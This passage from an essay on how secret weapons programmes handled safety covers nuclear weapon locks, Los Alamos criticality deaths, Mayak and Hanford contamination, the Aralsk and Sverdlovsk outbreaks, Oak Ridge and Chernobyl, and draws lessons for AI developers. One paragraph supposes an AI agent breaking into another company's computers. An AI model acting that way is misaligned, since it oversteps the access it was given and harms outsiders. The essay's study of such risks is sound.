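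The locks therefore spread slowly. The navy did not use them on its missile submarines for the rest of the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its long-range missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the officers technically complied with the safeguard but made it useless.

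The civilians who wanted locks on American nuclear weapons worried about theft and unauthorised war, while the officers who had to use the locks worried that the weapons would fail to fire. Both groups wanted the United States to survive, but that shared interest did not determine whether a particular weapon had a lock, which depended on which group got its way.

### Telling the enemy about the locks

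An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities, so the American government had its own reasons to want Soviet weapons locked. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the danger clearer in hindsight, because Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons without coded locks. An order from Moscow was the main thing that kept their officers from firing them.

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet leadership would adopt the idea. McNaughton revealed the principle and the reasons for it, but not how the locks worked, so the speech did not help anyone defeat them. Soviet engineers later built blocking devices of their own, though they may well have done so without this encouragement.

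After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for better storage and transport of the warheads that Russia inherited. It could do this only because Russia, poor and newly open, let American experts see some of what its safeguards lacked.

This kind of cooperation tends to suffer when relations between countries worsen. China and the United States opened a joint training centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says that competition between the two countries has since derailed official contact on the subject. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

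Safeguards for AI may be harder to share than locks for bombs. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, so a country loses little by explaining the idea to an enemy. But a method that makes an AI system more obedient also makes it more useful to a military rival. Methods for securing computers against theft, or for checking what a system has done, are probably easier to share.

### The Los Alamos deaths

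The physicists who measured how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction took the greatest personal risks at Los Alamos. If they brought slightly too much together, even for an instant, it gave off a burst of radiation that could kill anyone nearby (a criticality accident). In 1945 they were still moving some of the parts by hand.

On 21 August 1945 a part slipped during one of these experiments and Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose. The same kind of slip killed Louis Slotin in May 1946. Eight people were in the room, and the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* quotes a report that two of the others also received heavy doses. The National Park Service's *Slotin Building* says that few people had more experience with nuclear weapons than Slotin, who had assembled the core of the first one.

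Few people could have had a larger personal stake in a safe experiment than Slotin, who held the parts himself, or a better understanding of the danger. He knew that the method had killed a colleague but used it anyway, and his exposure and knowledge did not protect him. Experience may have made the risk easier to take, since every experiment that ends well makes the next one feel safer.

After the second death, the laboratory banned assembly by hand and hurried to finish a remote-control site in Pajarito Canyon, which opened in 1947. Operators there worked from a control room well away from the material, so a mistake would no longer kill the person who made it. Planners had chosen the canyon because its isolation would protect everyone else.

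According to *Lest We Forget*, a reader's letter about the site in the Los Alamos Daily Post, staff there worked 1.5 million hours without a disabling injury between August 1948 and August 1973. That is about 30 people working full time for 25 years, a good record for a small group. The letter also reports accidental chain reactions, spills and contamination. Remote control kept people far enough away to survive these accidents.

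Self-interest eventually produced an effective safeguard, remote control, but only after two men had died. Remote control took few resources for what it achieved, and the war that had justified the haste was over. The laboratory could have introduced it after Daghlian's death, or after either of the two less serious criticality accidents earlier in 1945.

### Which dangers leaders paid to prevent

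Leaders in these cases acted fastest when the danger was theft, mutiny or their own death. Soviet rulers accepted being less ready for war to keep warheads away from ambitious generals. American civilians made reluctant officers accept locks on their nuclear weapons. The physicists investigated the risk of igniting the atmosphere within weeks of thinking of it. The experimenters at Los Alamos waited longer for protection, but they were valuable and hard to replace, and their deaths were impossible to overlook.

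Sometimes, however, another fear outweighed leaders' fear of mutiny. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. As Feaver points out, such permission can spoil an enemy's plan for a first strike, but also makes it more likely that someone confused in battle will fire without good reason. Like Saddam Hussein in 1991, Eisenhower feared losing the ability to retaliate more than he feared a mistake by his own officers.

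Some secret programmes also studied slow or distant harm that hardly threatened their leaders. In March 1947, Frederick Reines of Los Alamos estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the whole planet's air. His classified report, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, was not requested by any regulator or newspaper. Another of his reports, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, reviewed where the fallout from a bomb on a tower would go, to help decide whether tests were feasible without harm to American lives, well-being and property.

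These reports count against a simple version of the pattern, in which secret programmes ignore any harm that falls on others. But a study is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up, moving or delaying a test. The accelerator at Oak Ridge was a larger expense for a danger that theory had nearly ruled out, and it would probably be the best counterexample if it had had no other use. But it also measured the fusion of light nuclei, which the hydrogen bomb's designers needed to understand, so the project would have had a reason to pay for such measurements even if nobody had worried about the atmosphere.

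Reines's second report dealt with harm to Americans. The United States held its largest tests in the Marshall Islands, where most of the people living downwind were not Americans and had no say. In January 1951 it also began testing smaller bombs in Nevada.

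## Who is harmed when a secret programme fails

A leader's wish to survive protects other people only when the same accident would hurt the leader too. The officials who ordered the American nuclear tests mostly lived far from the fallout. The Soviet plutonium works and germ weapons programme both endangered large numbers of outsiders, and researchers have worked out in some detail who suffered.

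### Waste in the Techa river

The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bombs at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Beria had it built hastily after the war, and its first reactor started in June 1948. Extracting plutonium leaves large amounts of radioactive liquid, and from 1949 the plant released much of it into the Techa, a small river that ran past dozens of villages.

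*Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that about 98% of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. About 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* explains that they drank the river water and cooked with it. They therefore took in radioactive strontium, which collects in bone.

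The managers knew that radiation was dangerous, since the programme had adopted safety rules for it in 1948. Once officials understood how far the contamination had spread, they began in 1951 to ban use of the water along the upper river. They also dug wells, built dams, fenced off the banks near villages, and sent most of the liquid waste to Lake Karachay, a small on-site lake with no outlet. Between 1953 and 1961 they moved about 7,500 people out of the villages nearest the plant.

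Most of this came too late for the people it was meant to help. Natural sources give most people a radiation dose of 2 or 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year. By the time the villagers left, the average dose in their villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 mSv. Standring and colleagues conclude that the evacuation did limited good because the villagers had already received most of their dose.

In the spring of 1967, part of the bed of Lake Karachay dried out, and the wind spread radioactive dust over an area where 41,500 people lived. The doses were much lower this time, averaging about 13 mSv for the 4,800 people living closest. The plant started filling in the shallow parts of the lake only after this.

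The evacuation along the Techa did not reach Muslyumovo, a mostly Bashkir village. In 1997, activists sailed down the river to draw attention to the people still living in the village (Kudrik 1997). In the summer of 2004, strontium in the river water at Muslyumovo was still six times the level at which Russian rules call for action.

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, maintained that Mayak had stopped its illegal dumping decades earlier. Slivyak (2011) disputed this, writing about a document obtained by the environmental group Ecodefense. According to the environmental organisation Bellona (2017), Russian regulators say the dumping ended in 2004, after a lawsuit. If so, the plant kept polluting the river for half a century after its managers learned what the waste did to people, and stopped only after outsiders could take it to court.

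### The explosion of 1957

In September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste at Mayak overheated and exploded. About nine-tenths of the radioactivity fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest north-north-east, away from the closed city, now called Ozyorsk, where the plant's workers and managers lived. This fallout covered a strip some 300 kilometres long, with 217 settlements and about 270,000 people.

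Officials evacuated about 10,200 people, destroyed contaminated food, and banned fishing in the lakes and drinking from them. They evacuated the nearest villages within days, but the last evacuees left almost two years after the explosion. The 1,054 people in the three nearest villages received an average dose of 570 mSv to the bone marrow.

Researchers measure the total harm to a population by adding up everyone's dose. Standring and colleagues give a total of 1,300 person-sieverts for the evacuees, or about 130 mSv each, and 4,500 person-sieverts for the roughly 260,000 people who stayed, or about 17 mSv each. People whose individual doses looked too small to justify moving them therefore received more than three-quarters of the total dose.

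A common rule of thumb is one extra cancer death per 20 person-sieverts, which would mean about 290 deaths from the explosion (5,800 ÷ 20). The rule is very uncertain at low doses. Even if it is right, nobody could identify those deaths among the tens of thousands of ordinary cancer deaths in a population of this size. The deaths would also have been spread over several decades, so a leader who cared only about his own position had almost nothing to fear from them.

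The clean-up exposed local people to more radiation. Bellona says that officials gave the workers, mostly women and children, rags and mops but no protective clothing, and told them that a coal boiler had blown up. In Freezerbox's *Inside the Zone*, residents of Tatarskaya Karabolka, a Tatar village in the contaminated zone, recall that officials left them where they were and put them to work. One of them, who has good reason to be angry, accuses the state of keeping the villagers there as a medical experiment. Prejudice may have played a part in who was left behind, but it can't explain every case, since Brodokalmak, one of the villages left on the Techa, is mostly Russian.

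### The workers at Mayak

The plant could not make plutonium without its workers, so a selfish leadership had more reason to protect them than to protect the villagers. In the early years it protected them poorly. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts their average dose from sources outside the body at about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. Most of this came from gamma rays, for which a milligray equals a millisievert, and international guidelines now recommend an average of no more than 20 millisieverts a year. Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, and they had no respirators until about 1958. According to the Environment & Society Portal, 17,245 workers received overdoses between 1948 and 1958.

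*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes these exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. This is probably part of the explanation, because some of the illnesses take decades to appear. But the plant measured its workers' doses from the start, and according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, doctors followed their health under a set protocol from the early years. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* also records immediate harm to 43 workers, who developed acute radiation sickness after short, intense exposures. The managers could see from their own records that people were receiving very large doses, but they kept the plant running.

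Conditions later improved a great deal, and in recent decades the average worker has received less than 5 milligrays a year. Workers hired up to 1982 received an average of 430 milligrays of gamma radiation over their careers. The average in the worst-affected village on the Techa was about four times as high. The two figures measure slightly different things, but some villagers, who didn't work at the plant or know what it made, clearly received more radiation than most of its workers.

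The plant's managers had a strong personal reason to prevent an explosion, because they lived with their families in the closed city, 5 to 10 kilometres away. An explosion happened anyway, and a different wind could have blown the fallout onto them. The people in Moscow who set the plant's targets did not face that danger.

### Hanford, the American equivalent

The United States made most of its early plutonium at Hanford, on the Columbia river in Washington state. Hanford did much less harm to its neighbours than Mayak did. Big Think, a popular science site, cites Russian scientists who estimated in the 1980s that radiation from two isotopes in a river near Mayak was about 1,000 times higher than downstream of Hanford. It adds that people near Hanford probably never received a higher dose from the river than from natural sources, and that exposure through the air peaked at about twice the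 natural level for one year. Hanford's workers also received substantially lower doses than Mayak's.

Some people received much higher doses than these averages suggest. In the 1940s and 1950s, Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine, which fell on pasture and passed into milk. The thyroid concentrates iodine, so small children who drank milk from local cows received especially high doses to the thyroid. A later federal study of about 3,400 people who had grown up nearby found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, though the doses were hard to reconstruct after so long.

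One release was deliberate. In December 1949 the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air, so Hanford processed fuel that was still unusually radioactive, without the usual exhaust filtering. The experiment, known as the Green Run, sent thousands of curies of radioactive iodine over farms and towns. Nobody warned the residents, who learned of it only in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of documents.

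Hanford's record is better partly because the Columbia carries hundreds of times more water than the Techa and dilutes whatever enters it, and partly because Hanford stored its most dangerous liquid in underground tanks instead of pouring it into the river. But the tanks still passed some of the harm on to other people. About a third of them have leaked or probably leaked, and the clean-up will continue for decades after the people who filled them have died.

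The leaders' own exposure to danger can't explain why the people running the two plants treated those living nearby so differently, since leaders in Washington, D.C. were as far from the danger as leaders in Moscow. The United States was richer and had more experience of running large chemical plants, and its officials could expect to answer one day to Congress, the courts and the press. Any of these could explain the difference, even if no leader feared for his own life.

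### Smallpox in Aralsk

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had not reported a case for ten years. The Soviet army tested germ weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea.

The programme did take some care over the site. Zilinskas thinks the island's isolation made open-air tests fairly safe for everyone else. The wind usually blew towards the distant southern shore, and ships had orders to stay 40 kilometres away.

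In July a research ship, the Lev Berg, left Aralsk to study the ecology of the sea. A 24-year-old fisheries scientist on board fell ill at about the end of the voyage, and her doctor did not recognise smallpox. She recovered, but her nine-year-old brother caught it, and eight more people after him. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, published a translation of the secret official report on the outbreak, which describes each patient. Three of the ten died, a woman of 23 and two babies. (Zilinskas later gave higher figures and dated the outbreak to 1972, but the official report is the better evidence.)

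The three people who died were unvaccinated, while the seven survivors had all been vaccinated at some point. According to the official report, health workers had vaccinated only 31.6% of the town's residents between 1966 and 1970. A thorough vaccination campaign before any smallpox test would have required few resources, and the Soviet Union had plenty of vaccine. When doctors recognised the disease, about six weeks into the outbreak, officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds of residents and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the town.

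The government did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO), although international rules required it to. The public learned of the outbreak only in 2001 and 2002. Bakyt Atshabar, the Kazakh scientist who supplied the official report, wrote that nobody had ever apologised to the town.

### Whether a weapons test caused the outbreak

The Soviet investigators did not mention weapons. They thought the scientist had caught smallpox on shore at one of two ports, which the ship visited on 29 and 31 July. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, argues that she breathed in virus from a weapons test when the ship passed the island on about 30 July. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to appear, and she told Zelicoff she fell ill when she got home, probably on 11 August. These dates fit infection at either port as well as they fit his theory.

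The scientist's own memory is better evidence. In 2002 she said that she had never left the ship and that women had not been allowed ashore. Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general who was once a senior figure in the weapons programme, also supports the theory. RFE/RL reported that he told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test had killed civilians. But he is a poor witness. He had earlier helped to spread a false explanation for the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and he wrongly said that everyone infected in Aralsk had died.

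Tucker and Zilinskas also published comments from outside experts, who disagreed with one another. Serguei Popov, who had worked in the Soviet programme for more than 16 years, said he knew it had tested a smallpox weapon on the island. Jack Woodall, a specialist in infectious diseases, thought the evidence was insufficient. He pointed out that smallpox was spreading from Afghanistan at the time, and that the Soviet authorities often hid ordinary epidemics, so their silence proves little. He also doubted that the virus could have stayed infectious over the 15 kilometres that Burgasov said separated the ship from the island.

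Another difficulty is that nobody else on the ship is known to have caught smallpox. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, thought this was because her work kept her on deck for long hours, including at night. Donald Henderson, who had led the WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox, accepted that a test might have caused the outbreak but rejected Zelicoff's further suggestion that the strain resisted the vaccine.

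Smithson treats the weapons test as established. It seems the more likely explanation, because two insiders support it and the scientist had no obvious reason to lie about going ashore. The question would be easier to settle if someone found preserved tissue from the victims and compared the virus with the Afghan strains of the time. If Woodall's doubts are right, Aralsk would no longer count as an accident of the weapons programme, though the government would still have hidden a deadly epidemic from its neighbours.

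### When the danger could reach Moscow

Smallpox, unlike the waste in the Techa, can spread to the people who make the decisions. Burgasov claimed he asked the General Staff to stop the Moscow train from calling at Aralsk. That risk may help explain why the authorities acted within days in Aralsk but took years to move the villagers on the Techa. Doctors also had an effective smallpox vaccine, whereas nobody could undo a dose of radiation.

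Zilinskas describes an earlier case in which danger to the capital seems to have changed policy. Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's germ-weapons institute near Moscow, caught plague while working on a vaccine. Before he felt ill, he travelled to the city to report on his progress and infected two people there. All three died. Kremlin officials decided that the institute was a danger to Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

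Zilinskas dates these events to 1937, but other histories put Berlin's death in December 1939, after the institute had moved. On that dating, his death cannot have been the reason for the move. If Zilinskas is right, the case is good evidence that leaders act when they are exposed to a danger themselves, since they acted as soon as it reached their own city. Even then, they moved the institute to a place where an accident would endanger other people, rather than closing it or ending its work on plague.

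### Protection inside the germ laboratories

The Soviet programme spent heavily on protecting its own staff, at least from the 1970s. Smithson, who has visited 16 of its facilities and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, describes sealed suites, isolation wards for infected workers and separate plants for treating waste. Scientists received combined vaccines before they worked with live pathogens, though the vaccines had harsh side effects.

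Some of this equipment, such as filters for the air leaving a building and systems for treating waste before it entered the sewers, mainly protected outsiders. A selfish leadership could still have wanted it, because many of the neighbours were the families of staff, and an outbreak in a nearby town might have revealed an illegal programme to foreign governments. Fear of exposure therefore gives a secretive developer a motive for containment that an open one lacks. This motive is strongest for accidents that outsiders would notice and trace to their source, and weak for harms like the cancers along the Techa.

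The safeguards did not always work even for valued staff. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who led a division at the Vector virus institute in Siberia, died of Marburg virus after a needle accident. Two years later the defence ministry named the strain that had killed him Variant U in his honour and approved it for use in weapons. American scientists may have done something similar. Retired staff from Fort Detrick, the centre of the American germ weapons programme, told a Baltimore newspaper in 2001 that the army had kept and used anthrax bacteria from a colleague who died in 1951.

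People who handled the finished weapons could be worse off than the scientists who made them. Smithson thinks the Iraqi soldiers who moved and guarded Saddam Hussein's weapons may not have known that some contained germs, or been trained to protect themselves.

### Did protection follow rank?

The leaders in Moscow were safe, and the scientists had vaccines and sealed suites while the villagers had contaminated water. Within the programmes, however, rank does not explain who was in danger, because senior scientists often did the most dangerous work, which they were the ones who knew how to do. Berlin was a deputy director and Ustinov led a division. Yefim Slavsky, a senior manager at Mayak, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, sorted through damaged reactor fuel himself in 1949 and received a large dose of radiation.

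People's usefulness to the programme explains the pattern better. Trained scientists were hard to replace and their illnesses delayed the work, while a villager's illness did not affect the plant's plutonium output. If this is right, a secret programme will protect outsiders mainly when they can disrupt its work or reveal its existence, or when safeguards for its own people happen to protect them too.

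Archival evidence would refute this if it showed that leaders had repeatedly delayed production, or given up something else they valued, to protect people who were no use to them and could not expose them. Evidence that officials moved villagers as readily as workers with the same dose would also count against it. The best counterexample so far is the decision in 1951 to stop sending most of Mayak's waste into the Techa. The villagers could not have forced it, and hardly anyone abroad knew that the plant existed. Some officials may have been horrified by what they found. But the lake gave them another place for the waste, so they did not have to choose between protecting the villagers and producing the bomb.

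The harm an AI developer suffers from a failure depends on the failure's size. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, for example, most of the harm likely falls on outsiders. Organisations often learn from accidents that hurt them, as Los Alamos did after accidents killed two of its own physicists. A developer whose early failures mostly harm outsiders therefore has less reason to improve its safeguards before a failure large enough to harm the developer too.

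## How secrecy keeps developers from learning about danger

A leader who would die in an accident has a strong motive to prevent it, but can act on that motive only if someone has noticed the risk. Often nobody knows enough to notice, because one group understands how a material behaves, another knows how the factory stores it, and the material is dangerous only when stored that way. Suppose 100 of a programme's 1,000 employees know the first fact and 100 know the second. If the knowledge were spread at random, about ten people would know both, and any of them could report the danger. Compartmentalisation is meant to reduce those ten to none, because spies would most like to recruit people who see how the parts fit together.

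### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed its bombs at Los Alamos, about 2,000 kilometres away. Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the plant was for. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a young chemist who arrived in October 1943, worked under threat of imprisonment with uranium, which was code-named Tuballoy.

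The physicist Richard Feynman, who led a small group of theorists at Los Alamos, describes in *Los Alamos From Below* how secrecy nearly caused a disaster. Oak Ridge kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 its samples contained, even though Los Alamos sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, said he would have to go and see what the staff were doing. The army objected that its policy was to keep everything Los Alamos knew in one place, but Segrè insisted and went.

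Segrè was walking through the plant when he saw workers wheeling a large container of a green solution of uranium in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way after purifying it. They saw no reason not to, and he asked whether it would explode.

The army had thought about this. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But they didn't know that water slows down neutrons, the particles that split uranium nuclei, and that slow neutrons split them far more effectively. A much smaller amount can therefore start a chain reaction in water. The reaction could kill people nearby, as separate criticality accidents at Los Alamos later killed Daghlian and Slotin, though it would not flatten the town. Every physicist at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons, but the workers at Oak Ridge, who all knew about the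 containers, did not.

The army first thought Segrè's visit had been a mistake because it upset the staff. Oppenheimer took the danger more seriously. He told Segrè to find every place in the plant where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely collect in one place. Feynman's group worked on dry powder and the other on solutions. The other group's leader was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead.

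Feynman found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room, but not another stack on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so an inspector who approved each room separately could have approved a dangerous arrangement.

### The decision to explain

The staff needed only to keep the boxes further apart and add a neutron-absorbing metal to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give them these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules they didn't understand. He added a sentence that Oppenheimer had given him for an emergency: Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

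Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms in its profile of him that he helped the Oak Ridge engineers work out how to store material safely, but we have only his word for the conversations.

If he remembered correctly, fear of an accident outweighed secrecy within minutes once someone with the authority to act understood the danger. That supports the self-interest argument, since the project needed the plant. But the army learned of the danger by luck. Segrè went to Oak Ridge to correct a measurement, and he would have had no reason to go if the staff had been measuring correctly.

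The explanation also did more than rules alone could have. The Oak Ridge engineers formed their own groups to calculate safe limits, and they redesigned the larger plant they were about to build. A few months later they showed Feynman the drawings for the new design, which was meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could make uranium build up. Feynman couldn't read the drawings, so he pointed at a symbol that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that an outsider's guess had exposed a fault they had missed, even though they understood the danger.

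Feynman saw a similar change among the technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. At first nobody told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, they finished nine in three months. People who know what their work is for can recognise when a result looks wrong. Some of the ninefold increase probably came from better supervision, because Feynman had just replaced a manager who was absorbed in playing with the machines. But the technicians also invented several of the new methods themselves, including a quick way to correct an error without starting again.

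### Anthrax over Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet army base in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The base produced the spores for weapons. The wind carried them south-east over a residential district and a ceramics factory. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that at least 66 people died. People fell ill up to 4 kilometres away, and animals up to 50 kilometres away.

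The best-known account of the cause comes from *Biohazard*, the 1999 memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. In his version, a technician removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and left a note asking for a replacement. The supervisor didn't copy the note into the logbook. The next shift checked the log, saw nothing unusual and started the machines, which blew spores into the night air for several hours before someone noticed the missing filter.

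Alibek did not work at Compound 19, so his account of the note and the logbook is second-hand. Other accounts agree on the filter but are less detailed:

- Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, also say that someone removed a clogged filter and the machines then ran for hours without one, but they take this mostly from a single earlier source.
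- Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, attribute the leak to maintenance staff who failed to replace a filter, on the evidence of people involved in the Soviet programme.
- Sahl and colleagues cite local sources for the vaguer statement that routine maintenance had compromised the filters.

Some Russian sources instead describe a defect in the exhaust system of the machine that dried the spores. They may be referring to the missing filter, or the equipment may have failed without anyone forgetting anything.

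If Alibek is right, the leak happened because one shift failed to pass on a message to another. Secrecy did not cause this, since both shifts worked in the same building on the same task, and the same mistake could happen in any factory. Secrecy probably mattered more in the months before. According to Dhawan and colleagues, workers had already complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. A safety inspector or a journalist might have visited an ordinary factory, but Compound 19 was breaking an international treaty and could not let either in.

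The Russian military has never accepted any of these versions. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, which a single leak could not explain, and that nobody on the base had fallen ill. He had compared three explanations by computer, and sabotage to discredit the institute scored highest. Sahl and colleagues later sequenced bacteria from two victims and found no sign of mixed strains in either. Two victims are too few to settle what infected everyone else, but the locations of the cases are stronger evidence of a leak. Nearly all the victims whom investigators could trace had been inside a narrow strip that extended downwind from Compound 19.

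### The story about tainted meat

Senior officers at the base learned of the leak but, according to Dhawan and colleagues, did not tell the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. The ministry must have found out soon afterwards, because American intelligence reported that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, was in Sverdlovsk that spring. Officials told the public that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. They had more than 100 stray dogs and other animals killed, gave families false reports of how their relatives had died and, by several accounts, had the KGB destroy most of the hospital records.

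The authorities did hand out antibiotics and vaccinate tens of thousands of people. But some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the leak, and antibiotics work best before symptoms appear. Telling doctors immediately that people had inhaled anthrax might have saved some of these victims.

Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's president, was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time. The wind could have blown towards him as easily as towards the ceramics factory, yet he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. If he was telling the truth, one of the most powerful men in the region was exposed to the danger and had no reliable information about it. But he had said nothing in public for years, which he explained to an interviewer by saying that nobody had asked, and this silence gave him a motive to say he had been deceived.

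The false story also misled independent experts abroad. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, examined the evidence for the CIA and doubted that there had been a leak. He met Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and told a US Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the tainted-meat explanation. He could not visit the city until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. There his team saw tissue slides that Russian pathologists had kept, which showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In 1994 he published his conclusion that the spores had come from the base.

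American intelligence analysts were right about the leak but wrong about how the later victims were infected. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, which seemed too long if everyone had inhaled the spores within a few hours, so the analysts concluded that the later victims must have eaten meat from contaminated cattle. They had overlooked experiments from the 1950s, which researchers later rediscovered, showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. Doctors everywhere could have learned the same thing from the hospital records.

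### What the programme could learn from Sverdlovsk

Governments that lie to the public don't always keep accurate records for their own experts. Even the secret Soviet report on the Aralsk smallpox outbreak omitted weapons tests, so a health official who read it could not have learned that a test might have been the cause. At Sverdlovsk, the cover-up apparently included destroying the medical evidence.

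Because of this loss, people still argue over how much anthrax escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram. William Patrick, who had worked on American germ weapons for three decades, said that he and other experts "hooted" at this. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had put the figure at up to 10 kilograms, which is 10,000 times the top of Meselson's range. Anyone designing safeguards for such a plant would want to know which estimate is nearer the truth, because if the lower one is right, even a very small leak could kill dozens of people.

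In February 1992 Yeltsin told President George Bush privately that the outbreak had come from an accident at a germ-weapons installation, and he said so publicly that May. He also told Bush that after the accident the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had told Ustinov to close the production facilities, but that the work had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton say that the army had to stop making anthrax in Sverdlovsk, and that a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, took over production. Scientists there developed a strain three times as lethal.

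The leadership had therefore learned that an anthrax plant should not be in the middle of a large city. It is unclear how much the engineers at other plants heard about the filter. Moving the work to Stepnogorsk reduced both the number of people a leak could reach and the chance that anyone outside would notice one.

### A power reactor from a secret industry

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was a civilian reactor that made electricity, but its design came from a secret industry. It was an RBMK, a type developed from reactors that made plutonium for bombs. The ministry responsible for the design, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the same ministry.

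*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, is the fullest official account of what people in this industry knew. Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote the report, which reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that reviewed the design documents in 1990 and 1991.

The RBMK had two weaknesses that could combine. First, some of the water that cooled the reactor boiled, and in many conditions more steam made the chain reaction faster, which produced more heat and then more steam. Second, a length of graphite hung beneath each of the neutron-absorbing rods that operators lowered into the reactor from above to stop the reaction. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, a column of water remained below the graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite first pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds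 the reaction at the bottom of the reactor could speed up.

A few fully withdrawn rods made little difference, but if nearly all of them were out, pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident damaged the first RBMK reactor, at the Leningrad power station, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one of the fuel channels. A ministry commission understood that the design was at fault, and in May 1976 it discussed measures that included a faster emergency shutdown system. The ministry did not build the system. Nobody told the people running the other RBMK stations the real cause, so the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had gone wrong at Leningrad.

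Compartmentalisation kept the truth from the people who most needed it, the operators of the other stations, which had the same type of reactor and the same weaknesses. The false explanation may have been worse than none, because it gave them a reason to think the problem was confined to one badly made part.

In late 1983 engineers discovered the flaw in the rods during start-up tests at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The scientists responsible for the reactor design warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that further analysis would probably reveal more hazards. This time the chief design organisation told every RBMK station that it planned to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA's experts concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten. Many people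 in the industry seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

Secrecy explains this failure less well than the one after Leningrad. The stations received a warning, but nobody acted on it, and the operators did not understand the danger. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, which they thought was to keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that the emergency system might not work with too few rods in place. They knew the rule but not the reason for it, and Feynman had refused to leave people at Oak Ridge in that position.

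During an electrical test on the night of the accident, the reactor's power fell much too low, and the operators withdrew almost all the control rods to raise it again. The computer that calculated how many rods were effectively still in place was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. When the operators started to shut the reactor down, its power surged and destroyed it. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months.

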